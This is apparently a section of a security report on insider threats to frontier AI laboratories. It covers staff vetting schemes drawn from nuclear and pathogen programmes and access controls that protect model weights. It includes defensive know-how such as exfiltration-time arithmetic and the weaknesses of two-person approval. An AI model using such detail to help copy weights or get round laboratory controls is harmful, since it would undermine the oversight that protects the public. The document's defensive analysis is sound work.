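These North Korean workers are infiltrators because they lie about their identities from the start, and they have succeeded in large numbers. But the scheme suits a state better than an extremist group. North Korea can train thousands of people, pay helpers abroad and tolerate many rejections, and it gains from almost any job that pays well. An extremist would have to get into one of a handful of companies. A small group might also not need a false identity, because a committed member with a real degree and no criminal record could apply under their own name. Better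 identity checks would stop many of the North Koreans but not that applicant.

People can gain access through a contractor without applying for a job at the laboratory. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview this way. They could use the model but did not obtain its weights. The weak point was a supplier, as it was with Aum Shinrikyo's software firms in the 1990s, but nothing suggests that these users had violent aims.

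### Has an insider stolen a model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no company or court has publicly confirmed that an employee of a frontier laboratory stole its model weights. Ding took chip and software designs. OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan took weights, and the Grok and ByteDance incidents involved tampering rather than theft.

Some leaks of model weights came from people outside the company that made the model. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model of unclear origin appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from copies that the developer had chosen to share, and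 neither model was dangerous by the standards of 2026. Meta and Mistral have since released stronger models for anyone to download. The leaks show that a single recipient can make a model permanently public, even without hostile intentions.

The lack of a confirmed theft from inside a laboratory is moderately reassuring. If a thief published the weights, researchers would soon recognise the model, as they did with Mistral's, but a thief who passed them quietly to a state or used them in private might never be discovered. Companies do not always disclose even smaller incidents voluntarily. ByteDance commented only after rumours had spread, and the complaint against Alfozan did not name OpenAI, which confirmed its involvement in a separate statement.

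### How the companies found out

The table compares the incidents that a company or a court has attributed to one of the company's own staff.

| Case | Access used | Harm | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Entry to the building | Recordings of confidential meetings | Staff found the device | Two days for the device, but probably longer if prosecutors are right about earlier recordings |
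| Ding, Google (convicted of theft) | An engineer's access to internal files | Theft of more than 2,000 pages | Officials learned of his Beijing presentation, then searched logs | About 19 months from the first upload |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | An engineer's access to internal files | Copying of confidential files | Routine review of security logs | 17 days |
| Intern, ByteDance (alleged) | Code for training models | Wasted computing in a research project | Not disclosed in detail | Probably weeks |
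| Unnamed employees, xAI (by its own account) | Editing Grok's instructions | Biased or irrelevant political answers | Users noticed | Less than a day in May 2025, uncertain in February |

Five rows are too few for statistics, and the delays depend partly on the start date each company chose. But the quickest discoveries involved something other people could see, such as an object behind a television or a chatbot's messages to baseball fans about South Africa. Only someone reading the logs could see that files had been copied. xAI apparently read its logs within three weeks, while Google examined its logs thoroughly only after learning something alarming about Ding from another source.

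An extremist who used an internal model to plan an attack would resemble Ding more than the person who changed Grok, because only the employee would see the model's answers. Ding had to appear in public to attract investors and profit from his theft. Alfozan, according to the FBI, had to return to the room to check on his recorder. But an extremist who had a few pages of useful output might do nothing more at work that a colleague could notice. A 19-month delay in detection would then be much more serious than it was for Google, which mainly lost a commercial advantage.

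## How are staff vetted, and how well does vetting work?

An extremist who misuses an internal model may show colleagues no signs of it, so a laboratory has good reason to vet people carefully before giving them access. Many employers confirm little more than a recruit's identity, work history and criminal record. Operators of nuclear weapons sites also test people for drugs, send them to a psychologist and repeat most of the process every year.

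Martin and Mercer divide trustworthiness into four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Work and education records are good evidence of competence, and a history of lies, debts or arrests is some evidence about integrity and consistency. Intentions leave the fewest records. An extremist may fill in the application form truthfully, do the job well and always arrive on time, and still want to hurt people. Vetting therefore probably works less well against extremists than against fraudsters.

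### What each check can reveal

Checkers verify an applicant's identity first, because later searches, such as criminal record checks, are useless if they return somebody else's record. They compare documents and identity numbers with official records, and stricter schemes also take fingerprints. These checks should expose many applicants with false identities, such as the North Korean workers, but not an extremist who applies under their own name.

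Employment and education checks confirm whether an applicant held the jobs and earned the degrees on their CV. A thorough checker also asks why each job ended and whether the employer would take the person back. The answers depend on the former employer's candour, and Nidal Hasan's uniformly positive evaluations show how misleading an employer's account can be. Criminal-record checks find convictions, and sometimes arrests, in places whose records the checker can search. Credit checks find debts that might make someone easy to bribe. These checks help against insiders who act for money, the most common motive in the British study, but an ideologue may have no debts.

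A review of public sources, mainly social media and other published writing, is the ordinary check most likely to find open support for violence. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had earlier written a post of this kind, though a reviewer would have had to link it to him. Reviewers cannot see beliefs that a person keeps private or shares only with friends, and they can easily misread what they find, such as a bleak essay about AI. The law also limits what employers may ask about belief or nationality.

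Interviews let an employer ask about gaps and contradictions in the paperwork. They can also reveal grievances or attitudes to rules that no document records. But interviewers are generally poor at detecting lies from a person's manner, so interviews are most useful when the interviewer can check the answers against known facts.

Government clearance investigators have powers that a company lacks. They can speak to neighbours and former colleagues, examine finances and foreign contacts, and search official databases. The databases are especially important for detecting extremism. According to First Advantage, which sells background checks, the US Department of Homeland Security considers identifying people with terrorist ties a job for government because it requires a watchlist closed to the public. A laboratory that relies on a commercial screening company therefore cannot search the most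 relevant database, and even that watchlist lists only people whom an agency has already noticed.

Periodic re-checks repeat some of these searches after hiring. They can find a new conviction or debt, but someone who has adopted violent beliefs may have neither. For example, a second records search on Ilyass Boughalab, a Belgian nuclear technician, might have found nothing new before he left for Syria.

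### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, runs one of the most demanding vetting schemes with published rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* applies to people who work on nuclear explosives, who handle or guard the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, or who know the weak points in its protection during transport. Managers can nominate other jobs, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make this unnecessary and, if so, introduce those controls where practicable. AI laboratories could sensibly tighten controls first too, since removing access that a job doesn't need is less intrusive than examining an employee's private life.

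A candidate must first have a "Q" clearance, the department's highest. The supervisor then reviews the candidate's behaviour, using personal knowledge of them. A doctor gives the candidate a physical examination, and a psychologist gives a written test and an interview, adapting the interview questions to the candidate's answers. The candidate takes drug and alcohol tests and must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

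According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a management official makes a recommendation based on all these results, a security specialist then reviews the person's file, and a senior official decides whether to certify the candidate. The supervisor, medical staff, management official and security specialist repeat their reviews every year. The psychologist also interviews the person every year but repeats the written test only every third year. Random drug and alcohol tests come at least once a year, and failing to appear within two hours counts as a refusal.

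Between reviews, staff must report any condition of their own that might affect their reliability, and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five days or more must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties.

The rules list 13 kinds of behaviour or condition that should concern a supervisor, including deceit, threats to life or property, uncontrolled anger, repeated financial irresponsibility and signs of unusual stress. The list does not include political or religious beliefs, although its last entry covers any unusual conduct that suggests unreliability. The programme is therefore much better at detecting personal problems than ideological motives. An employee who had come to favour mass murder but remained calm, sober and solvent would not match the list until they said or did something that revealed their views.

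Much of the medical vetting also depends on what people choose to tell the examiners. In a 2026 Department of Energy hearing case, officials suspected deceit because an employee had described symptoms of post-traumatic stress differently to the government's veterans' service and to the programme's own examiners. Those officials had two accounts to compare, but often there will be only one.

A supervisor who has reasonable grounds to doubt someone's reliability must remove them from sensitive duties immediately. Removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay or benefits. When officials later decide whether to certify the person, they must resolve any doubt against them. This standard is easier to defend for a small number of jobs involving nuclear weapons than for ordinary employment, where it would be harsh.

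### Access to US nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants have to vet a larger workforce that changes more often and includes short-term maintenance contractors. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put more emphasis on these workers' reliability and ordered tighter control over their access. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, gave plants until 31 March 2010 to comply. Sharif Mobley, the worker later accused of al-Qaeda involvement, had left the industry by then.

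The rule covers anyone who can enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort and anyone who could harm safety or security electronically, even from another location. An equivalent rule at an AI laboratory would include a remote engineer with administrator rights.

With the applicant's written consent, the plant confirms their identity and checks their employment over the past three years. It must contact every employer from the most recent year and, for each month of the two years before that, the employer the applicant worked for longest. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant must record this and find another source. It also checks the applicant's criminal and credit records and asks people outside the family about the applicant's character. Applicants take a psychological test, and those with a worrying result or an especially sensitive job also see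 a psychologist or psychiatrist.

Once people have access, their colleagues do much of the monitoring. Everyone in the scheme must pass an examination on recognising dangerous behaviour, take refresher training about once a year and report any such behaviour they see. They must also report their own arrests and other serious legal trouble. Supervisors review each person annually. Plants repeat the criminal and credit checks within five years for most people and within three for those in the most sensitive jobs, including network administrators. People in those jobs also have a new psychological assessment within five years.

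Several provisions would have helped with weaknesses that Mobley's career exposed. Plants share the results of their checks, and anyone refused by one plant cannot enter another, even under escort, without going through initial vetting. This makes a new employer more likely to learn of a previous employer's concerns. The rule still depends on someone reporting the first concern, which Mobley's workmates apparently failed to do.

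Plants must also vet the people who do the vetting, because anyone who handles the files could leak or alter them. They must arrange an independent audit of the whole vetting system about every two years, and of vetting services provided by off-site contractors every year. Managers review the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days and remove anyone who no longer needs to go there. Applicants who are refused access can see the reasons, add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but they stay out during the review.

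### The FBI check for work with dangerous pathogens

American scientists who want to work with organisms such as the anthrax bacterium need approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI first carries out a security risk assessment, which is mainly a search of records. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), the applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and analysts then search criminal, immigration and terrorism records, some mental-health records, and classified FBI files that include current federal investigations.

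The analysts look for a fixed set of disqualifying facts, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, unlawful presence in the United States, and committal to a mental institution. People whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of knowing involvement with terrorism are also ineligible. The check doesn't include interviews with the applicant's friends or a psychological test. Some employers run their own suitability programme, and according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, anyone there who is able to get hold of an agent has to join it. The *FAQ* also says that someone without approval should have an approved escort.

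An approval lasts three years, during which the FBI is automatically notified if an approved person is arrested. Foreign-born applicants are also enrolled in a similar alert system based on immigration records. This is an advantage over a one-time employer check, but the alerts depend on events such as arrests and do not detect a change in someone's beliefs.

By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments for the Federal Select Agent Program and found 500 people ineligible, or about 0.6 per cent. The program reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. The FBI identified 18 ineligible people during that year. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell into the mental-health category. None was ineligible because of suspected terrorism.

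Such figures are hard to interpret because they would be zero whether extremists were extremely rare among microbiologists, stayed away because they knew about the check, or passed it undetected.

| | Human Reliability Program | US nuclear plants | FBI pathogen check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Full clearance, with a yearly file review | Identity, employment, credit and criminal records | Criminal, immigration, terrorism and some mental-health records |
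| Psychological test | At the start and every third year | At the start, and within five years for the most sensitive jobs | None |
| Interview with a psychologist | Every year | If the test is worrying or the job is especially sensitive | None |
| Reports from colleagues | Compulsory | Compulsory | Outside the FBI's check |
| Repeat of the main checks | Every year | Within five years, or three for the most sensitive jobs | Every three years, with alerts in between |

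### What AI laboratories do, and what they could borrow

Frontier laboratories publish much less detail about vetting than the rules for these schemes contain. Google and OpenAI had reportedly tightened staff screening by mid-2024 over fears of Chinese espionage. Laboratories do not routinely disclose which jobs require extra checks, how often they repeat those checks or how many people fail, so outsiders cannot compare companies. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it needed to invest more against sophisticated insiders, but this concerned its security as a whole and does not show whether its vetting was strong or weak.

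Background checks at technology companies typically cover criminal records and past employment. Some security researchers want laboratories to go much further by borrowing methods from government security clearances. Investigators would examine the finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental-health treatment and social media of people in the most sensitive jobs. They would repeat the investigation periodically, and again when someone gained significantly more access.

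Governments could help vet laboratory staff by extending formal clearances to researchers at private companies, or by running selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. Formal clearances would also let officials show a laboratory's cleared staff classified warnings about a threat. But US clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, and frontier laboratories employ many researchers from other countries. A company that insisted on clearances could lose some of its best people or end up depending on the few who had them.

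The case for clearances also rests mainly on espionage. Questions about foreign travel and unexplained money are better suited to finding someone like Linwei Ding, who was building a company in China, than a home-grown extremist with ordinary finances. Interviews with former colleagues would probably be more useful against extremists, since a colleague may have heard the applicant defend killing. Clearances have failed to stop both kinds of insider. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, and Hasan was a serving Army officer.

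Most of the benefit of vetting applicants for extremism would come from searching government databases and interviewing people who know the applicant. A laboratory could start the interviews without waiting for new laws. To use the databases, it would need a partner in government and an agreed rule on what happens when a search finds something, since officials may not want to reveal that they are investigating the applicant.

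### Bruce Ivins and the records nobody followed up

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. CBS News reported that he died of an apparently deliberate overdose in 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him. Because he died before he was indicted, the case never went to trial.

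In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel to study Ivins's psychiatric history for lessons on preventing another attack. Its nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials from the American Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered. The Justice Department obtained hundreds of pages of his sealed medical records. They went back to 1978, which CBS News noted was two years before Fort Detrick hired him.

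In a report made public in March 2011, the panel concluded that Ivins's long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a clearance or handling dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. The panel also found that he had failed to disclose his illness on medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour (Washington Times, 2011). Evidence of disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who pursued it, according to the panel's report as quoted by Good Morning America.

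This was more a failure to use information than to collect it. Another questionnaire would have relied on Ivins's own answers. A doctor with his permission to speak to those who had treated him might have learned much more, and the panel recommended requiring anyone seeking such a clearance to release their medical records.

The drawback of that recommendation is that some people will avoid treatment if it can end their career. The employer may then have a more troubled employee with less on their record. Mental illness is also a poor predictor of violence, since the great majority of people who have it never attack anyone. The FBI's check is narrower, counting a formal finding by a court or committal to an institution but not ordinary treatment. As far as the published accounts show, Ivins met that test only in the last weeks of his life, when he was committed. The panel believed that the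 committal prevented a mass shooting.

The whole case calls for caution. The panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI during its investigation, and the panel studied the records of a man whom investigators had already named as the killer. Warning signs are much easier to pick out in those circumstances. Ivins's guilt is also disputed. NPR (2011) noted that a separate review had found the scientific evidence insufficient by itself to prove that he sent the letters, although the behavioural panel thought his psychiatric history added considerable circumstantial evidence. Some of his colleagues maintained that he was innocent.

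The lesson about vetting holds even if they were right. According to the panel, a man who threatened to go out in a "blaze of glory" had spent decades around lethal bacteria. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* quotes Saathoff on the man's "ability to lead a parallel life", which helps explain why those closest to him saw so little.

An AI laboratory should be careful about treating Ivins as the model of a dangerous employee. The panel attributed to him the motives of revenge and a wish for personal and professional recognition, and it described no political or religious cause. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) adds that the panel did not try to profile a bioterrorist, and that none of its members thought such a profile existed.

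### Why a biosecurity board opposed a national programme

After Ivins's death, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to ensure that people who worked with dangerous pathogens were reliable. One option was to require every such laboratory to vet staff with a programme like the one for nuclear weapons personnel, with medical examinations, psychological tests, credit checks and perhaps polygraphs. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national programme of this kind.

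The main reason was that the board found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify people who would become insider threats. It had consulted experts on psychological assessment and heard from laboratories that already had such programmes. The board also expected the burden to drive talented young scientists into other fields or countries, which would slow the development of vaccines and treatments and might leave the country less safe. It thought that researchers who had to work apart from their colleagues might become isolated, which could even increase the insider threat.

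The National Academies encountered the same worry about recruitment in their 2009 study. It was so widespread that the committee devoted a chapter to screening and managing staff.

The board also argued that controls developed for nuclear weapons suit pathogens poorly. Most pathogens occur in nature, so guarding a laboratory's stock removes only part of the danger, and a tiny sample can grow into a large one, which makes an inventory unreliable. Pathogen research was also mostly open and took place largely at universities. AI laboratories fall somewhere between nuclear and pathogen facilities. Model weights are even easier to copy than bacteria are to grow, but frontier models do not occur in nature. A private company also has more freedom than a university to decide who may enter a building or open a file.

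The board's reasoning was weaker when it treated the fact that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the FBI check as evidence that employers were already screening people extremely effectively. It acknowledged that the prospect of a check might also deter unsuitable people. But a low failure rate cannot show that screening works unless someone knows how many dangerous people passed. The board had also not been briefed on the most important case, Fort Detrick's handling of Ivins.

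The board preferred to strengthen the culture of responsibility, with leaders who took the problem seriously and staff who knew what to report. Many of the people it consulted considered this the best defence, but that is expert opinion, and the board had no better measurements of whether culture works than of whether psychological tests do. Its proposal was cheap and unlikely to drive anyone away, which is a fair reason to prefer it when the evidence for every option is poor.

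The board and the later panel on Ivins disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. The board doubted that tests could predict which apparently normal scientists would become dangerous. The panel found that officials had failed to follow up Ivins's history when his behaviour was already troubling. A laboratory can accept both findings by spending less on predicting who might become violent and more on making sure somebody acts on specific warnings.

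### Why most alarms would be false

Extremists are so rare that even a very good check would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 staff, one of whom is an extremist, and uses a check that catches 80 per cent of extremists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The check would flag about 50 innocent people and at most one extremist.

The check would wrongly flag 1 per cent of the 4,999 innocent employees, or about 50 people. It would have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the extremist and a 20 per cent chance of missing them. The probability that a flagged person is the extremist is therefore 0.8 / (50 + 0.8), or about 1.6 per cent.

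These figures are illustrative and generous. Nobody has measured how often any check catches extremists at AI laboratories. A laboratory may also have no extremists, in which case every flag would be false.

Making the check more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught every extremist, 98 per cent of the people it flagged would still be innocent, because the 50 false flags would remain. Flagging fewer innocent people would help much more. The check would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 6,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Interviews and personality tests are unlikely to come close to that accuracy.

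A second check on the flagged people could considerably improve the odds that a flagged person is the extremist. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, an average of about 0.5 innocent people and 0.64 extremists would fail both checks. A person who failed both would then be the extremist about 56 per cent of the time, but the two checks together would miss the extremist 36 per cent of the time. The checks would also have to rely on different evidence, because two reviewers who read the same angry post would probably make the same mistake.

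Repeating a check every year increases the number of innocent staff who are wrongly flagged. If the errors fell at random each year, about 245 innocent employees would have received at least one false flag after five years. That is nearly one in twenty, enough for most people at the company to know someone who had been wrongly flagged.

Checking fewer people is a better way to keep the number of flags manageable. If a laboratory applied the same check only to the 50 people who could copy its model weights, it would expect one false flag in every two rounds of checks. Each flag would be just as likely to be wrong as before, assuming extremists were equally common in that group, but a security team can investigate one colleague carefully and fairly, and would struggle to do so for 50 at once.

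The US National Research Council made a similar calculation for the polygraph in a 2003 report. It imagined 10,000 people taking the test, ten of them spies, and assumed a fairly accurate polygraph. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them innocent. If they set it so that few innocent people failed, the total would drop to 41, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

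Spies in the Council's example were five times as common as extremists in the laboratory example, but the Council's results were worse because its test wrongly flagged innocent people more often. The Energy Department's reliability programme can still include a polygraph for some jobs. Some people confess during the examination, which is useful and shows that pressure can produce information, but it is little evidence of how accurate the machine is.

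This arithmetic applies to predictions of future conduct. The FBI's pathogen check avoids part of the problem because its analysts look up facts they can usually get right, such as whether a person has a serious conviction. Whether that person is dangerous is less certain, but the law excludes everyone in the category regardless. Most of the 500 people whom the FBI has found ineligible were probably never going to attack anyone.

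### What vetting is still good for

Vetting can prevent harm by deterring dangerous people from applying, even if it never catches anyone. The NSABB suggested this as one possible reason for the low failure rate among scientists. Deterrence depends on what applicants believe about the check, so an imperfect check may work well as long as its flaws are not obvious. Deterrence should work best on people with something to hide, such as a false identity or a conviction. It would have less effect on an extremist with a clean history, and none on an employee who radicalises after joining.

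Nobody knows how much vetting deters extremists from applying, because people who never apply leave no data. An extremist who expects to fail a laboratory's checks might instead look for work with one of its suppliers, so vetting should also cover contractors and subcontractors who have access, as it does at nuclear plants. The checks will also deter some loyal applicants who dislike the intrusion or fear that an old mistake will count against them.

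Flags are more useful when they lead to something milder than rejection. In the example, a flag raises an employee's chance of being the extremist from one in 5,000 to about one in 64, nearly 80 times higher. A one-in-64 chance is far too low to justify dismissing someone, but it may justify delaying their access to the weights for a few weeks while a person with good judgment looks at the reason for the flag. Many of the 50 innocent employees would then face only an awkward conversation and a change of task.

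The Energy Department already removes people from sensitive duties without treating the removal as proof that they are unfit. A laboratory that did the same would have to guard against temporary removals becoming permanent because nobody wanted to be responsible for ending them. Colleagues will notice when a researcher loses access to a project, and a few months away from the best models can damage a career in such a fast-moving field.

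People therefore need a way to answer the allegation. The pathogen scheme allows only narrow appeals. In 2009 an applicant could challenge errors of fact but not argue that an old offence no longer mattered, and in 2024 none of the four appeals succeeded. The nuclear plants' procedure is a better model for a laboratory, because the plant tells the person the grounds and lets them give more information to an impartial reviewer. The plant denies them access until the review is over, and a laboratory could likewise withhold access to the model weights while the employee did other work.

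## Which access controls stop a trusted employee from acting alone?

A laboratory can withhold model weights from an employee under review only if it already controls who can reach them. Access controls apply to everybody, so they still protect a laboratory when vetting has missed an extremist. They are meant to ensure that one person's permission is never enough to do serious damage.

The table rates eight controls against the four harms an extremist employee could cause. The ratings are judgments based on how each control works, not measurements.

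| Control | Misusing an internal model | Copying the weights | Taking research methods | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege with expiring access | Some | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Compartmentalisation | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Two-person rule | Little, except for the least restricted models | Strong | Little | Strong |
| Limits on outbound data | None | Strong | Little | None |
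| Restricted interfaces | None | Strong | Little | Some |
| Confidential computing | None | Strong | Little | Some |
| Reviewed and logged changes | None | Some | None | Strong |
| Safeguards on internal use | Strong | None | Little | Little |

Only the last control protects well against misuse of an internal model, which is probably the most practical option for an extremist who wants mass casualties.

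### Least privilege and expiring access

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current task needs. RAND includes a basic version in SL1, where each of a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources, has fixed permissions. This is crude because an engineer who fixes the company's website may have the same access as one who trains models. At SL2, the security team tracks what each person, device and program can access, and frequently removes permissions that are no longer needed.

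Employees tend to accumulate permissions because they keep their old access when they change projects. Making access expire limits this. At SL3, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and people have to renew their permissions periodically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend "just-in-time" access, in which an engineer requests a permission for a particular job and automatically loses it afterwards. An employee who radicalises in their third year would then have only the access needed for their current work, rather than everything accumulated since joining. Each request also gives someone an opportunity to ask why the access is needed.

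RAND caps the number of people with the most dangerous kinds of access. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Everyone else can still use the model normally. If one employee in 2,000 were hostile, cutting a group from 2,000 people to 20 would reduce the average number of hostile people in it from 1 to 0.01. The real reduction would be smaller, because an infiltrator would try to get one of those 20 jobs.

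These limits depend on the administrators who grant permissions. An administrator who can approve their own request without anyone noticing effectively has every permission in the company, so changes to the access system need at least as much protection as the model weights.

### Compartmentalisation and OpenAI's shared code

Least privilege achieves little unless the laboratory also divides its information and systems. If it keeps all its code in one place, an employee who needs to see any of it can see all of it.

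Some OpenAI staff were raising security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). A fuller text of the story, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), reports that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service.

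OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights or all of its code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed. Reuters' story relies on five unnamed people, and some of them may have outdated knowledge. But OpenAI evidently saw a problem. One person said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

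The shared repository's size and complexity may have deterred some would-be attackers, but that protection is gone now that AI agents can search it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with broad access may also reveal restricted information to someone who could not have opened the original document. Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, allegedly used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and which of them would probably meet Saudi ministers. An assistant should be able to search only what its user is allowed to read. A laboratory also has to be careful about training models on its own secrets, because a model might repeat them to any employee who asks.

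Laboratories have also divided their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

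OpenAI had introduced some of these controls earlier. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes an earlier Financial Times report on fingerprint scanners, computers kept off the internet, and "information tenting", which limited who could see sensitive algorithms or discuss projects in shared spaces. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the changes accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. More than a year later, Alfozan allegedly planted a recorder in an executive conference room that he was not authorised to use. Room restrictions can prevent this only if the company enforces them at every entrance to a sensitive area.

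Besides guarding against espionage, restricted offices make it harder for a violent employee, or someone who has followed an employee through the front door, to reach executives and researchers. They do much less to stop a remote employee with a powerful account.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, a second authorised person must approve or witness a sensitive action. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve the making of any full copy of the weights.

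Suppose one employee in 2,000 is hostile, and the system assigns approvers so that their loyalty is unrelated to the requester's. The chance that both are hostile is 1/2,000 × 1/2,000, or one in four million. If the requester is hostile, requiring an approver cuts the chance that a harmful request is approved from certainty to one in 2,000.

This calculation assumes that loyal approvers refuse every harmful request. But approvers are busy, and they usually trust their colleagues. If loyal approvers let through one harmful request in 20, a hostile employee's chance of getting approval rises to about 5 per cent. The chance that a random requester is hostile and gets approval rises about 100-fold, from one in four million to one in 40,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from careless approvers, so a laboratory would gain much more by getting them to read requests properly than by vetting them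 again.

Careless approvals are more dangerous when an employee can make repeated requests. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of being approved carelessly, a hostile employee who makes 14 requests has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one approved. An approver who refuses a request on security grounds should therefore report it to the security team, and the employee should not simply be able to ask somebody else.

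The assumption of independence does not hold if an extremist group has placed two members in a laboratory. Suppose one of them is among 20 people who can approve the other's request. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance of a hostile pair is one in 20 instead of one in 2,000. If the requester can choose the approver, a hostile pair is certain. RAND's limits on access therefore involve a trade-off. Keeping the authorised group small reduces the number of people who could abuse their access, but it also makes two infiltrators in that group more likely to be paired.

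Insiders do sometimes collude. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, several insiders conspired in about 10 per cent of the crimes at guarded facilities, far more than chance would predict. Loyal approvers may also act under threat, as the managers at the Northern Bank did. For the most sensitive actions, a laboratory could require a third approver from a different team, who is less likely to be a friend of the first two or to work for the same manager.

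At SL4, RAND adds a mandatory wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to see and block it. This helps when one attacker has gained control of two employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. RAND also allows no way around the approval system, such as a special command for forcing a change through.

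Threshold cryptography can enforce the rule where software permissions might fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this method, which divides control of a secret key among several people. In the simplest scheme, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but one point is not enough because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of points required to three or more. Even an administrator with full control of one person's computer would then lack enough information to use the key.

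### Limits on outbound data

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could send the whole model in about 4.4 hours, so an employee who started the transfer in the evening could finish before anyone arrived for work. The same transfer would take 200 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its model weights. It acknowledged in its accompanying report on the new protections that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

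The 200-day figure is somewhat optimistic. RAND points out that a model can still work fairly well with four bits per parameter, which reduces the copy to a quarter of its size. Part of a model might also be useful to a thief, and researchers may find better ways to compress models. RAND therefore advises laboratories to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their apparent size, or 200 gigabytes in this example.

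RAND's examples of limits are much tighter than 10 gigabytes a day. For SL3, it suggests limiting the total yearly output from systems where staff can run their own code to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For SL4, it suggests 5 per cent, but with a limit that applies to every connection and is enforced in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more.

| Limit on a 2-terabyte model | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (200 GB) |
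|---|---|---|---|
| None, at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 20 days |
| 5 per cent a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 per cent a year | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

A twenty-day delay helps only if somebody is watching the traffic. At 1 or 5 per cent a year, stealing the model would take so long that it would probably be obsolete before the theft was complete. But a network limit does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, so RAND combines it with disabled ports and, at SL4, a ban on personal devices near the weights.

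The limit is hard to apply to a public chatbot, whose answers also have to leave the company. Ten gigabytes is roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text, which would give each of 100 million daily users about 25 tokens, or one sentence. A laboratory therefore needs a separate, text-only route for answers to customers, with its own checks for unusual output.

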